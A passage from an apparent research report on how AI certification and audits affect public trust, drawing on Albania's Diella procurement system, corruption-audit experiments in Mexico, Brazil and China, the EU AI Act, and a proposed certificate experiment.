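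There is little evidence about what Albanians think of Diella. Opposition members of parliament banged on their tables when Rama presented his programme, and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. The opposition then boycotted the vote, which the government won with 82 of 140 seats. Fortune (2025) notes that they did not explain how the government would use Diella to hide corruption. Their protest may reflect their opinion of Rama more than their opinion of AI.

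Prime9ja quotes two reactions on Facebook. One person wrote, "Even Diella will be corrupted in Albania," and another predicted, "Stealing will continue, and Diella will be blamed." The first person thinks officials will control the machine, while the second thinks it will give them an excuse. The second fear is reasonable because a court can't imprison a program as it can a minister. Two comments cannot show how common such views are.

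### Whether automation narrows officials' discretion

The builder is right that a program can't be bribed, but officials choose who supplies it, decide how it scores bids, maintain the data it uses and may overrule it. If she distrusts those officials, she has reason to distrust the program too. Whether she should trust it more than them depends on whether automation removes more opportunities to cheat than it creates.

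An invented example shows how the answer depends on the design. Suppose officials write the requirements for a tender, check documents, score bids and approve the winner, and each step independently has a 70% chance of being done honestly. The chance that all four are done honestly is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. The table shows what happens if a program takes over the checking and scoring.

| Arrangement | Steps where an official could cheat | Chance that all are honest |
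|---|---|---|
| People do everything | Requirements, documents, scoring, approval | 24% |
| A program checks and scores, and nobody can tamper with it | Requirements, approval | 49% |
| The same, but officials set the scoring rules | Requirements, approval, scoring rules | 34% |
| The same, but officials can also alter the registries it uses | Requirements, approval, scoring rules, registries | 24% |

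The builder might expect the second arrangement but get the fourth. Even these figures hold only if officials cheat independently. If one group controls every step, so that either all the steps are honest or none are, the chance of a clean tender stays at 70% however much of the work a program does.

Automation also raises the potential gain from corruption. A company can win one contract by bribing a clerk to score its bid generously, but it might win contracts for years by corrupting the person who sets an automated system's scoring rules. On the other hand, an inspector can examine one set of rules far more easily than the private judgments of hundreds of clerks.

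Rama answers sceptics by saying that every step will be auditable and that anyone will be able to review the process manually. This would be a serious safeguard if losing bidders and journalists could carry out reviews without the agency's permission. If only state auditors could, the value of their audits would depend largely on who appointed them, as it did with the factories in Gujarat.

The plan could also prevent some forms of cheating. Rama argues that officials will no longer be able to manipulate a company's documents, because the data will come directly from the registries. An official could not deliberately lose a rival's tax certificate on the last day, or accept a forged one from a friend. A simple database might provide most of this benefit, since it does not depend on whether Diella's decisions are sound or free of corruption.

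Albania's own figures suggest that governments can limit discretion without AI. According to the Media and Information Agency, Rama said that direct negotiation without prior publication, in effect without competition, fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. The new AI system cannot have caused this, because it had not yet been built. But the figures come from the government, and they measure a kind of favouritism that is easy to count. Officials can still rig a tender with four bidders by writing the requirements for one of them. The alleged kidnapping over AKSHI's contracts also dates from 2025.

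### What a government seal might do

None of the studies above showed distrustful people an AI system with a government seal, so the seal's effect on them can only be inferred. Under the earlier model, official approval would do little to reassure someone who prefers AI because she expects officials to be corrupt.

A seal might also lower a person's trust in an AI program by connecting it to the state. Suppose she thinks a privately made program has an 80% chance of being fair if officials have no influence over it, and a 30% chance if they do. If she initially sees a 20% chance of official influence, she puts the overall chance that the program is fair at 70%. If a ministry's seal makes her raise the chance of influence to 60%, her estimate of fairness falls to 50%. She has no way to know whether the ministry did anything more than test the program.

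This loss is less likely for a system such as Diella, because everyone already knows about the connection that a seal would reveal. It is more likely for a private hiring tool or medical chatbot that people had thought of as independent.

One finding from the Global Dialogues counts against this prediction. Over three rounds, people trusted their chatbots to act in their best interests but did not trust the companies behind them to do what is right. A company has far more influence over a chatbot it makes than a ministry has over one it certifies. If people can trust a chatbot while distrusting its maker, they may also be able to ignore a seal from a ministry they distrust.

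Chatbot users can judge many of the answers for themselves, and their own experience may matter more to them than the company's reputation. A builder who loses a tender judged by an AI program cannot repeat the tender to see whether the program was fair. She has to rely on what she believes about the people behind it, so a certification seal from an institution she distrusts could do more harm there than on a chatbot.

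Researchers have not yet run the label experiment in low-trust societies. It could settle the matter if they used a private AI system and also asked participants how much control they thought the government had over it. If a ministry's seal lowered trust mainly among people who expected corruption, and also made those people think the government had more control over the system, the seal would have linked the system to the institution they distrust.

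## How published audit findings can lower trust

A regulator that audits AI systems honestly will sometimes have to announce that one failed, and the announcement could lower trust even in systems that passed. If a bank's credit tool fails, for example, the bank's customers learn something about that tool, but they may also start to doubt the tools at other banks and the state that let all of them onto the market.

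### Why people react differently to the same findings

Suppose a regulator audits ten randomly chosen credit tools and announces that three are unfair. One borrower had expected 10% of tools to be unfair, and another 60%. If each gives the audits as much weight as her earlier opinion, the first now expects 20% and the second 45%. The announcement has therefore lowered the first borrower's trust and raised the second's.

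The second borrower has to believe the figure, though. If she thinks the regulator hides half of all failures, she takes three published failures to mean six real ones and still expects 60% of tools to fail. How the regulator chose the tools also matters. If it picked ten that customers had complained about, the results are weak evidence about other tools, but a headline may not mention how the ten were chosen.

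People also have to decide what the failures mean for their opinion of the state. *Anti-Corruption and Political Trust* (Fang, Lai and Xia) describes the same problem with corruption cases. A government may uncover many cases because it is honest and searches hard, or because corruption is common. Citizens who see only the number of cases have to choose between these explanations, and those who already think well of the government tend to choose the first.

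Most research on such reactions is about politicians rather than AI. It includes two experiments in Mexico in which researchers gave voters the findings of real audits.

### Audit flyers in Mexico

Mexico's federal auditor checks how mayors spend a fund meant for water, drainage, roads and other works in poor areas. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized experiment in 2,360 voting precincts across 12 municipalities before the 2009 municipal elections. In 150 precincts, households got a flyer stating the share of the fund that the mayor had spent corruptly, for example through fake receipts or inflated invoices. In 300 others, the flyer gave spending figures but did not mention corruption. The remaining precincts got no flyers.

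Compared with the neutral flyers, the corruption flyers lowered turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 52%. The mayors' parties lost votes equal to 0.43% of registered voters, but their challengers lost twice as much (0.86%). Chong and colleagues suggest that some voters concluded that no politician could stay honest. Published findings against some AI systems could similarly harm systems that had passed their audits.

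A survey of 750 voters after the election found that the flyers mostly did not change people's opinion of their municipal government. Among those who got neutral flyers, 45% already thought it was dishonest. Where the auditor had found that more than 66% of the spending was corrupt, however, the corruption flyers raised the share who thought the government dishonest by 36 points. The exact size of that increase is unreliable, because the estimate comes from only two municipalities and the survey reached only about 150 people across all the precincts with corruption flyers.

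Worse opinions of the mayor can't explain all of the fall in turnout. Where the flyers reported that less than a third of spending was corrupt, turnout fell by 1.8 points even though people thought no worse of the municipal government. Where the figure was between one third and two thirds, turnout hardly changed.

Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment before the 2015 elections, in 678 precincts across 26 municipalities. Their leaflets used the same auditor's reports on the same fund, and showed voters the share of money spent on unauthorised projects or projects that did not help the poor, which averaged 21%. This time the leaflets raised the vote share of the mayors' parties by 2 percentage points.

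The incumbent party gained votes mainly where the leaflets reported little misspending and where voters already thought badly of the party. A voter who assumed that the mayor had misspent half the money would be pleasantly surprised to learn that the figure was 21%. Reardon's *When Does Information about Corruption Help or Hurt Incumbent Parties?* reports that figures below 35% significantly raised the party's vote share. Arias and colleagues also found little sign that news of serious misspending made people lose confidence in elections. Turnout fell by about 1 percentage point where the leaflets reported 20 to 30% misspending, roughly what people expected, but rose by about half a point where they reported none or more than 50%.

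The flyers in the earlier experiment reported corruption, with figures as high as 100%, while those in the later one reported misdirected spending, with figures no higher than 58%. This may explain part of the difference. The explanation based on expectations also lacks direct evidence of what voters believed before the election. The researchers could not afford a survey then, so they estimated those beliefs from the answers that people without flyers gave afterwards.

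The leaflets gained the party votes, but on average they did not change how honest people thought it was. The researchers suspect that cautious voters preferred a party they now knew more about. Still, the experiment shows that publishing bad results need not hurt an organisation if people expected worse. A regulator may have less to fear from publishing the failures of AI tools in a country where most people assume the tools are rigged than in one where people assume they work.

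### Whether the people who expose wrongdoing get credit

Knowles and Richards, whose theory of trust in AI depends on visible punishment, would expect people to trust the authorities more after seeing them punish someone powerful. Poertner and Zhang tested this in *The Effects of Combating Corruption on Institutional Trust and Political Engagement*, using surveys that happened to be under way when courts sentenced two former presidents. In June 2013, a court sentenced Argentina's Carlos Menem to seven years in prison over illegal arms sales while Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey, was in the field. Poertner and Zhang compared people interviewed in the week before the sentence with people interviewed in the week after. They made the same comparison, using two weeks on each side, for Costa Rica's Rafael Ángel Calderón, whom a court sentenced for embezzlement in October 2009.

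| Change in trust after the sentence, on a four-point scale | Argentina | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | −0.26 | −0.63 |
| Congress | −0.20 | −0.46 |
| Political parties | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| People compared | 428 | 125 |

Trust in the courts fell at least as much as trust in politicians, although the courts had imposed the punishment. Argentines also became more pessimistic about the state's progress against corruption, and the share who did not intend to cast a valid vote rose by about 9 percentage points.

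Poertner and Zhang think the sentences reminded people of the original crimes. Weak punishment is another possible explanation, since Menem was a senator with immunity from prison and could still appeal. But trust also fell in Costa Rica, where Calderón had no such immunity. Menem's sentence may also have reminded Argentines how slowly their courts worked, since his case began in 1995.

The Costa Rican sample is very small, and the true fall in trust in the courts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95. Both comparisons cover only a few weeks, so they can't show whether trust recovered. They also concern the sentencing of one famous person, which is a poor substitute for the regular, predictable punishment Knowles and Richards have in mind.

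Brazil's municipal audits are a closer parallel to AI audits. From 2003, the federal comptroller's office (CGU) chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams to check how they had spent federal money. In *Anti-corruption Audits and Citizens’ Trust in Audit and Auditee Institutions*, Barbabela combined the audit reports with surveys of 1,602 people in 85 municipalities, 21 of which the CGU had already audited. People in audited places trusted their local government and the CGU slightly less than people elsewhere, but both differences could easily be due to chance. With so few municipalities, the study could have missed a modest fall in trust or a small rise.

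In ten of the audited municipalities, the CGU had found signs of serious corruption. People there trusted their local government about as much as people in unaudited places did, but trusted the CGU 0.39 standard deviations less. The findings seem to have lowered trust in the auditors themselves. This result is weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because the lottery decided which places the CGU audited but not which ones were corrupt. Corrupt municipalities may differ in other ways that make people distrust a federal agency.

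Barbabela suggests that mayors, who often influence local radio, may have persuaded people that the auditors were treating them unfairly. People may also have lost faith in the CGU because so little happened after its reports. In early 2008, auditors in the town of Nova Lima found signs of inflated costs at a sewage plant, but a court did not sentence the former mayor until 2016. The CGU can't prosecute anyone itself. An AI regulator could lose trust in the same way if it announced that a credit tool was unfair and then had to leave it running for eight years.

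### Conflicting results from China

China's anti-corruption campaign, which began after Xi Jinping took power in 2012, is a much larger test. By October 2017, the authorities had investigated about 350,000 officials and publicised many of the cases in detail. China is not a low-trust society by the usual survey measures, so the campaign mainly shows how people who report high confidence in their government react to bad news about it.

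For *How corruption investigations undermine regime support*, Wang and Dickson surveyed 3,874 people in China in 2010 and 4,128 others in the same places in 2014, then compared changes in support between provinces with many investigations and provinces with few. Each additional 200 investigations, about the average number per province, lowered support for the central party by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect came from people who had believed officials were honest, and the researchers found no effect among those who already doubted it. Because every province had some investigations, the study can't show whether the Party would have been more popular without an anti-corruption campaign.

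Fang and colleagues tracked the same people's trust in local government from 2012 to 2016. In 2014, people in cities with 38 more investigations were about 2 percentage points less likely to trust it. By 2016 the effect was weaker on average and differed by education, with trust rising among highly educated people and falling among the less educated. The researchers suggest that Chinese schooling teaches people to view the government favourably, so highly educated people were more likely to see the investigations as evidence of honesty.

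The two studies have conflicting findings about who lost trust. Fang and colleagues found a larger fall among people who had had unpleasant experiences with officials, though such people might be expected to be harder to disappoint. Perhaps they had blamed only an individual official before and now blamed the whole local government. They may have had no similar experience with the central party, which the other study examined.

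Other research found that fighting corruption raises trust. MIT News' *How authoritarian leaders maintain support* describes experiments by the political scientists Lily Tsai, Minh Trinh and Shiyao Liu. They showed nearly 2,400 people in China pairs of fictional officials with randomly varied records. Participants preferred officials who punished corruption, by up to 25%, and thought them more competent and more moral. Punishing corruption mattered about as much as providing welfare or running fair elections, but less than managing the economy. Bonneau re-examined the study for the Institute for Replication and found its results robust.

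*Flies, tigers, and the leviathan* (Huhe, Chen and Chen, 2022), which used surveys of real attitudes, also found that crackdowns on senior officials increased trust, though not by enough to reverse a general decline in support for the government.

The experiments with fictional officials probably produced different results from the negative studies because participants learned different things. They compared an official who punished corruption with one who did not, so the punisher looked good. Someone who reads about a real investigation also learns that a local official took bribes for years and that nobody stopped him. Publicity for an AI audit would reveal both the enforcement and the wrongdoing, and its net effect on trust might depend on whether the news is mostly about the regulator that caught the bank or the borrowers the bank had turned away.

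Pan, Shu and Ye write in *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns* that investigations increasingly appear to make people see more corruption at first and less later. If AI audits follow the same course, a government that surveys the public a year after publishing the first audit failures might abandon a scheme that would have gained trust by its fifth year.

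### Whether constant checking breeds suspicion

Some philosophers and sociologists think auditing can damage trust even when it finds nothing wrong. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that audits, targets and league tables had not restored trust in doctors, teachers and other professionals, and might be making suspicion worse. Professionals who must meet targets have reason to serve the targets instead of their patients or pupils, which gives the public a new reason to distrust them. Publishing more information doesn't necessarily help, because people may write evasively when they know outsiders will read it. O'Neill wanted accountability that left professionals room for judgment and relied on independent inspectors who understood the work.

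Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of its work, and that organisations reshape themselves to be easy to audit. Such audits may reassure people without giving them much information, and when one fails, the usual response is to demand more auditing. An AI company could similarly have its best engineers prepare documents for the auditor while nobody checks whether its hiring tool rejects good applicants.

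The opposing view is that institutions are safer to trust when they have checks against their own failures and abuses. A nurse can trust a surgeon she has just met partly because the hospital would investigate if patients kept dying. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued in *Trust* (1999) that democracies gain trust by building distrust into their rules, through elections, limited terms, independent courts and a free press. John Braithwaite's essay *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* (1998) similarly combines checks on power with a culture of trust between people.

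Johann Laux applies this idea to AI in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). The people who oversee AI may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so Laux proposes designing their jobs on that assumption. Overseers would have to give reasons, serve limited terms and decide collectively, among other safeguards.

O'Neill and Power object mainly to bad auditing, so much of their criticism is compatible with organised distrust. Sztompka raises a harder problem for low-trust societies, because he thought that checks support trust best when they are always available but seldom needed. One conviction of a minister in twenty years suggests that ministers are mostly honest, if people believe the court would have convicted any others who were guilty, while a conviction every month suggests that they are mostly dishonest. Similarly, where many AI systems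 are bad, an honest auditor has to publish many failures, so audits will reassure people least when they are most useful.

### Distrust that people should keep

A passing audit result should not always end distrust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and set their premiums. Independent agencies may have certified that the system meets every requirement, but the insurer still earns more if it overestimates the risks. A customer therefore has good reason to be wary of how the company uses the system, and better engineering alone would not change that. She may also object to a machine making such decisions at all, and no accuracy test can resolve that objection.

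Paaßen and colleagues treat trust and distrust as separate attitudes that one person can have towards the same system. An insurance customer might trust a program to predict diabetes accurately but distrust the insurer's reasons for wanting the prediction. A published audit could strengthen both attitudes by confirming the program's accuracy and revealing how the insurer uses its predictions. A survey that measured only how much she trusted the system would not show that both had increased.

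Paaßen and colleagues cite psychological research in which distrust helped people detect false information but also led them to reject true information. A customer who dismisses every finding as company propaganda is no better protected than one who believes them all, and she may turn down a medical program that would have caught her illness early. Her distrust is useful if it leads her to ask who gains from the system and lessens when she gets a good answer.

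The same test applies to a fall in trust after a failed audit. Suppose people believe that 90% of credit tools are fair, and audits of a random sample find that only 70% are. If people then lower their estimate to 70%, trust has fallen by 20 points because assurance worked. If they lower it to 40%, part of the fall is a mistake, perhaps because they think the regulator is hiding other failures. If 90% was right all along but publishing one notorious case lowers the estimate to 70%, fair tools lose trust they deserved. In the Mexican municipality of Tlajomulco de Zúñiga, the flyers reported that 100% of the mayor's spending from the fund was corrupt, which gave anyone there who had thought the municipal government honest good reason to think less of it.

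## Whether assurance brings trust closer to what is deserved

If a fall in trust after a failed audit can be an improvement, a rise in trust after a certificate can do harm. The earlier model of the borrower and the auditor can show when that happens if we add a figure for how honest auditors really are. The model included only the borrower's belief about their honesty, which may be too high or too low.

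### Four combinations of auditing and belief

The share of certified credit tools that are good depends on how many auditors are honest, whatever the borrower believes. With the same invented numbers as before, 76% of certified tools are good if 90% of auditors are honest, and 56% are good if 30% are honest.

These are good and poor auditing in the table. A borrower who believes the auditors thinks 90% of them are honest, and one who doubts them thinks 30% are. The last column shows a borrower who ignores the certificate and gives every tool a 50% chance of being good.

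| | Chance that a certified tool is good | Her estimate | Her error | Her error if she ignores the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good auditing, and she believes the auditors | 0.76 | 0.76 | None | 0.26 too low |
| Good auditing, but she doubts the auditors | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.20 too low | 0.26 too low |
| Poor auditing, but she believes the auditors | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.20 too high | 0.06 too low |
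| Poor auditing, and she doubts the auditors | 0.56 | 0.56 | None | 0.06 too low |

The certificate improves her estimate in three of the four cases, though only a little when she doubts good auditors. But if she believes poor auditors, she would do better to ignore the certificate, because it moves her estimate from slightly too low to much too high. Anyone who took TRUSTe's seal as a sign that a website was safer than others made this kind of mistake.

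Distrust limits how far a certificate can mislead someone into overrating a tool. If every auditor is dishonest, a certified tool is no more likely to be good than any other. A borrower who thinks 90% of auditors are honest then overestimates the chance that the tool is good by 0.26, while one who thinks 30% are honest overestimates it by only 0.06. If every auditor is honest, a certified tool has a 0.82 chance of being good. The first borrower then underestimates that chance by 0.05 and the second by 0.26.

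People in high-trust societies are more likely to believe auditors, so they have more to lose when the auditing is bad. Low-trust societies miss more of the benefit when it is good. Most Danes, for example, trust their parliament and courts. Denmark may also have unusually good auditors, in which case Danes would be right to believe them, but their trust in parliament is not evidence that the auditors are good.

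An error matters only if it changes what the borrower does. Suppose a good tool would save her $100 and a bad one would cost her $200, so that using a tool pays only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being good. The trusting borrower then uses certified tools and the suspicious one does not. The trusting borrower gains an average of $29 per tool if auditing is good and loses an average of $32 if it is poor, while the suspicious borrower neither gains nor loses. Their different opinions of auditors would make no difference if a bad tool cost only $100, because both would use certified tools, or if it cost $400, because neither would.

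### Satisfaction with rules that few people know

The Melbourne survey allows a rough check of whether people's satisfaction with AI rules depends on the rules they have, though opinion surveys cannot show which of the four cases a country is in.

Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents whether regulation of AI was adequate, whether the law helped make its use safe, whether there were enough procedures to prevent problems, and whether there were enough safeguards for them to feel comfortable. Across the four questions, 43% of answers were positive. The share was highest in India (73%) and Nigeria (70%), and lowest in Finland, Japan and New Zealand (23% each).

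Many of the satisfied respondents cannot have been judging rules they knew of, since 83% of all respondents knew of no AI rules in their country. Even if everyone who knew of a rule was satisfied, at least 26% of all respondents were satisfied without knowing of one. In India, where no more than 49% knew of a rule, at least 24% were satisfied without knowing of one.

The table sets satisfaction beside Gillespie and colleagues' description of the law at the time of the survey, in the winter of 2024 to 2025. Their description does not cover Nigeria or New Zealand.

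| Rules at the time | Share satisfied with the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Broad range of measures in force | China 69%, Singapore 52% |
| Comprehensive AI law passed or designed, not yet fully in force | Latvia 52%, Romania 47%, South Korea 37%, Germany 33%, Finland 23% |
| AI-specific law under debate | India 73%, Australia 30%, Canada 27% |
| Guidelines, but no comprehensive law | Saudi Arabia 68%, United Arab Emirates 68%, Türkiye 50% |
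| Several initiatives, but no unified approach | United Kingdom 33%, United States 29% |

Satisfaction has little to do with the rules. Latvians were more than twice as likely as Finns to be satisfied, although both live under the EU AI Act. Indians were more satisfied than Singaporeans, although India was still debating a law and Singapore already had many measures in place. In Germany, satisfaction fell from 41% to 31% between 2022 and 2024, on a slightly narrower set of questions, even though the EU adopted the Act in that period.

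Most people in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also agreed that there was already too much regulation of AI. They may have been thinking of other laws, expressing a general feeling about their government or about technology, or agreeing with whatever statements they were given.

None of this proves that Indians trust AI too much. Privacy and consumer law can protect people even without a law on AI, and a country with few rules could still have good systems. Most of the Indian respondents were also graduates. But if people are satisfied with rules that do not exist yet, a government can hardly use their satisfaction as evidence that its AI assurance works.

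The Finns' low satisfaction may be closer to the facts, since the AI Act's checks on hiring and credit tools did not apply then and still don't. Gillespie and colleagues consider caution in advanced economies a reasonable response to the state of regulation, not a deficit to correct. They also deny that the enthusiasm in emerging economies is "blind optimism", because people there report harms from AI much as others do, along with larger benefits. This is a fair point about chatbots but less reassuring about credit tools, because people who don't know that a tool misjudged them can't report the harm.

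How much trust a system deserves can also depend on where people use it. If a medical chatbot answered reliably in English but often made mistakes in Hausa, a level of trust that was reasonable in London might be dangerous in Kano. A certificate based on English tests would increase the danger if Hausa speakers believed it. To find out whether people in trusting countries trust AI too much, researchers would have to test the systems in the languages those people use.

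### Relying on AI without checking it

More direct evidence of over-trust comes from the workplace. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it, 42% that they did so at least sometimes, and 56% that they had made mistakes in their work because of it.

Relying on AI without checking its output is sometimes reasonable. Nobody needs to verify every spelling correction, and checking everything would cancel the time saved. But the mistakes show that some people checked too little. The true shares may be higher than reported, because people are reluctant to admit careless work even in an anonymous survey.

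Trust seems to be part of the reason some employees engage less critically with AI. Gillespie and colleagues modelled what predicts critical engagement, meaning habits such as verifying AI output and considering a tool's limitations. Other things equal, employees who were one standard deviation more trusting of AI at work scored .24 standard deviations lower on critical engagement. Those who knew more about AI scored higher (.41).

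If a certificate raises trust, it may also make people check less. A personnel manager might, for example, stop reading rejected applications because the hiring software is certified. Yet employees whose organisations governed AI well, for example by monitoring systems and making someone accountable for them, engaged slightly more critically (.11), so controls don't have to make people complacent. Unlike a logo, a certificate that listed the groups of applicants the auditor had not tested would give the manager a reason to keep reading.

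Training is only a partial remedy. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to engage critically most of the time (53% against 40%), but they were also more likely to use AI in complacent or inappropriate ways (63% against 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often they used it. They may check carefully when a task seems risky and hardly at all when it doesn't. All these results come from a survey at one point in time, so they can't show that trust causes people to stop checking. It could also be that people who never check find fewer mistakes and trust AI more as a result.

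### More trust or better-placed trust

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". If that is the problem, the purpose of assurance is to increase trust. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification on similar grounds. Lawmakers would set minimum requirements, standards would give the technical specifications for meeting them, and independent certifiers would check companies against the standards. Because legislation is slow, certificates could give buyers and regulators some basis for judging companies in the meantime.

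*Closing the AI Trust Gap* accepts that certificates may change little if buyers don't care about them, and that they matter in other industries because of the surrounding market and policy. It also proposes revising the thresholds for certification as independent audit capacity grows, so certificates would be on sale while auditors were still scarce and the measures immature. Buyers who believed the early certificates could be in the worst of the four cases.

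In the model, raising trust can conflict with making it accurate. Suppose the auditing is good, the borrower rightly believes in it, and she learns every result, including the fails. About 60% of tools pass, and she gives each of those a 0.76 chance of being good. The other 40% fail, and she gives each of those a 0.11 chance. The audits are useful to her because they raise her trust in some tools and lower it in others, but her average across all tools stays at 0.50, the same as before the audits.

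If auditing is poor and someone still believes in it, about 87% of tools pass and that person's average trust in them rises to 0.68. The tools are no better than before, so none of the increase is deserved, yet a government that judged its scheme by average trust would prefer the poor auditors.

Good audits can justifiably raise average trust, either because companies improve their tools or because people had been too pessimistic about them. A trust survey alone can't show whether trust rose for one of these reasons or because of the mistake in the example.

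Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, object to trying to maximise citizens' trust regardless of how well AI systems work. They call the likely result "manufactured trust" and find it especially worrying where governments use AI to make important decisions. They accept that unconditional distrust can undermine public services, but see some vigilance as necessary for fairness and accountability. On this view, citizens help the system work when they ask for the evidence behind a certificate.

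Few people openly argue that the public should trust bad systems. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates trust from trustworthiness and calls for calibrated approaches to both technical robustness and social expectations. Gillespie and colleagues likewise write that high trust and use are not ends in themselves. People disagree more about what to measure. Surveying a thousand people on whether they trust AI costs a government a modest sum, but finding out whether that trust is deserved also requires testing the systems.

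### Acceptable risk and the EU's AI Act

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU built a confusion between trustworthiness and acceptable risk into its law. They examined the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, focusing on AI in public services. Under the proposal, a high-risk system could go on the market if its remaining risks were "acceptable", and the Commission treated such a system as trustworthy. In most cases, the system's developers would judge which risks were acceptable.

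An AI system can pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy. A benefits agency might use a program that wrongly flags one honest claimant in a hundred for fraud. Its developer may find this acceptable because human officials make more mistakes. A claimant from a group that the agency has treated badly may disagree, and Laux and colleagues think that such groups can have good reason to distrust signals that satisfy everyone else. In their view, trustworthiness concerns the institution that uses the AI as well as the technology, and it requires repeated checks, communication and accountability rather than a single threshold that a system passes before it goes on sale.

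The proposed AI Act also relied on people's trust in regulators to produce trust in AI. Studies of other technologies find that people who trust regulators are more willing to accept the risks, but it is unclear whether the trust causes the acceptance or the reverse. Laux and colleagues point out that if trust in regulators is the cause, the Act can reassure only people who already trust those who apply it. This would make it least effective in countries where that trust is low, such as Romania. If people's attitude to the technology instead shapes their trust in regulators, their experience of AI will matter more than the Act.

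Laux and colleagues warn that trust can also be manipulated. Several studies found that people trust an automated decision more if a human takes part in it. A developer could therefore raise trust by adding a human overseer who has almost no effect on the decisions. People may also be too lenient with machines, since research cited in the article found that they were less outraged by discrimination by an algorithm than by the same discrimination by a person.

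*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more sympathetically, treating its risk classes and the CE marking, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules, as stand-ins for trustworthiness. People can use the mark as a shortcut while regulators oversee the accuracy of the process behind it. This is a reasonable division of labour, because nobody can investigate every system they depend on. But it relies heavily on the regulators, particularly for the hiring and credit tools that makers will check themselves.

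How strictly the law defines acceptable risk also matters. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the European Commission's proposal to reduce risks "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's test of what is "reasonably" acceptable. It argues that the Parliament's approach fits better with trustworthy AI and places a proportionate burden on companies. Courts have long decided what is reasonable in negligence cases, so a judge could overrule a developer who too readily considered a risk acceptable. That would answer part of the objection about who decides, though only for people who trust the courts.

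Some of this criticism concerns a draft of the Act. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the adopted version sets no explicit goal for human trust. Lawmakers could therefore say they promised only trustworthy systems, but they would still need to explain how people are supposed to recognise them.

### Testing whether certificates help people tell good from bad

An experiment could measure whether a certificate helps people rely on good systems and avoid bad ones. It might work like this:

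1. Participants predict which of a set of past borrowers repaid their loans, and earn money for each correct answer.
2. Each participant gets advice from an AI tool. Chance decides whether it is a good tool, which is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, which is right 60% of the time.
3. Some tools carry a certificate. Chance decides whether it comes from a ministry, a local audit firm or a foreign laboratory.
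4. The researchers ask participants beforehand how honest they think each of these certifiers is.
5. They then count how often participants follow the advice of good and bad tools.

The researchers would also have to decide how often bad tools get the certificate. If they gave certificates out at random, the certificates would contain no information, as in a country where every auditor is dishonest. To match the model's good auditing, they could certify 91% of good tools and 28% of bad ones. To match its poor auditing, they could certify 97% of good tools and 76% of bad ones.

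The most useful result would be how much more often people follow good tools than bad ones. Suppose participants without any certificates follow good tools 60% of the time and bad ones 50%. If certificates changed these figures to 75% and 40%, they would have helped. If the figures instead became 75% and 65%, trust in both kinds of tool would have risen by 15 points, and participants would be no better at telling them apart.

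Participants should not see the right answers until the end, because borrowers rarely find out whether a credit tool judged them correctly. The study would also need several high-trust and several low-trust countries, because two countries such as Denmark and Romania differ in too many ways besides trust. For the same reason, the best evidence would come from comparing people in the same country who differ in how much they trust the same certifier.

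Several experiments use parts of this design. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest it. One group got an automated adviser with no information about its quality. A second was told that TÜV, an inspection body best known in Germany for checking cars, had certified the automated adviser, and a third was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. A fourth group got a human adviser.

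| Automated adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| No information on quality | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically proved | 3.04 | €56,020 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, which is striking because TÜV is a real and well-known certifier. However, the description also stated that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Participants who took this seriously had little reason to trust a certified adviser more, so their response may have been sensible. The money was also imaginary, which gave them less reason to care who had checked the adviser.

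Participants reacted far more strongly to results than to certification. Half then learned that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the first group, although participants were told that the outcome was partly due to the market. People who ignore a certificate and judge a system by one lucky investment are not well calibrated either. But Tausch and colleagues varied the outcome but not the adviser's true quality, so they could not measure whether people relied on the better advisers.

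In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants earned money by identifying the real John or Jane Doe from transcripts, with help from an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the worst AI was less accurate than guessing. Some participants learned the AI's accuracy before their final guess. However, this information came from the experimenters, while in real life people have to decide whether to believe the certifier.

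An experiment on labels for AI-generated images, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), included some incorrect labels. The answers supported the hypothesis that people rely on the label, which makes a bad labelling scheme dangerous. These labels described where an image came from, not how good a system was. The earlier experiment on identifying bacteria comes closer to addressing quality, but it did not compare certifiers.

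Reliance is the easier part to measure. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found over-reliance on an AI assistant of about 35% and under-reliance of about 41% in one task. The rates were much the same whether or not participants had to report how much they trusted the assistant, so researchers could probably ask about trust during the experiment without distorting the results. They should ask about the certificate separately, since one interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance.

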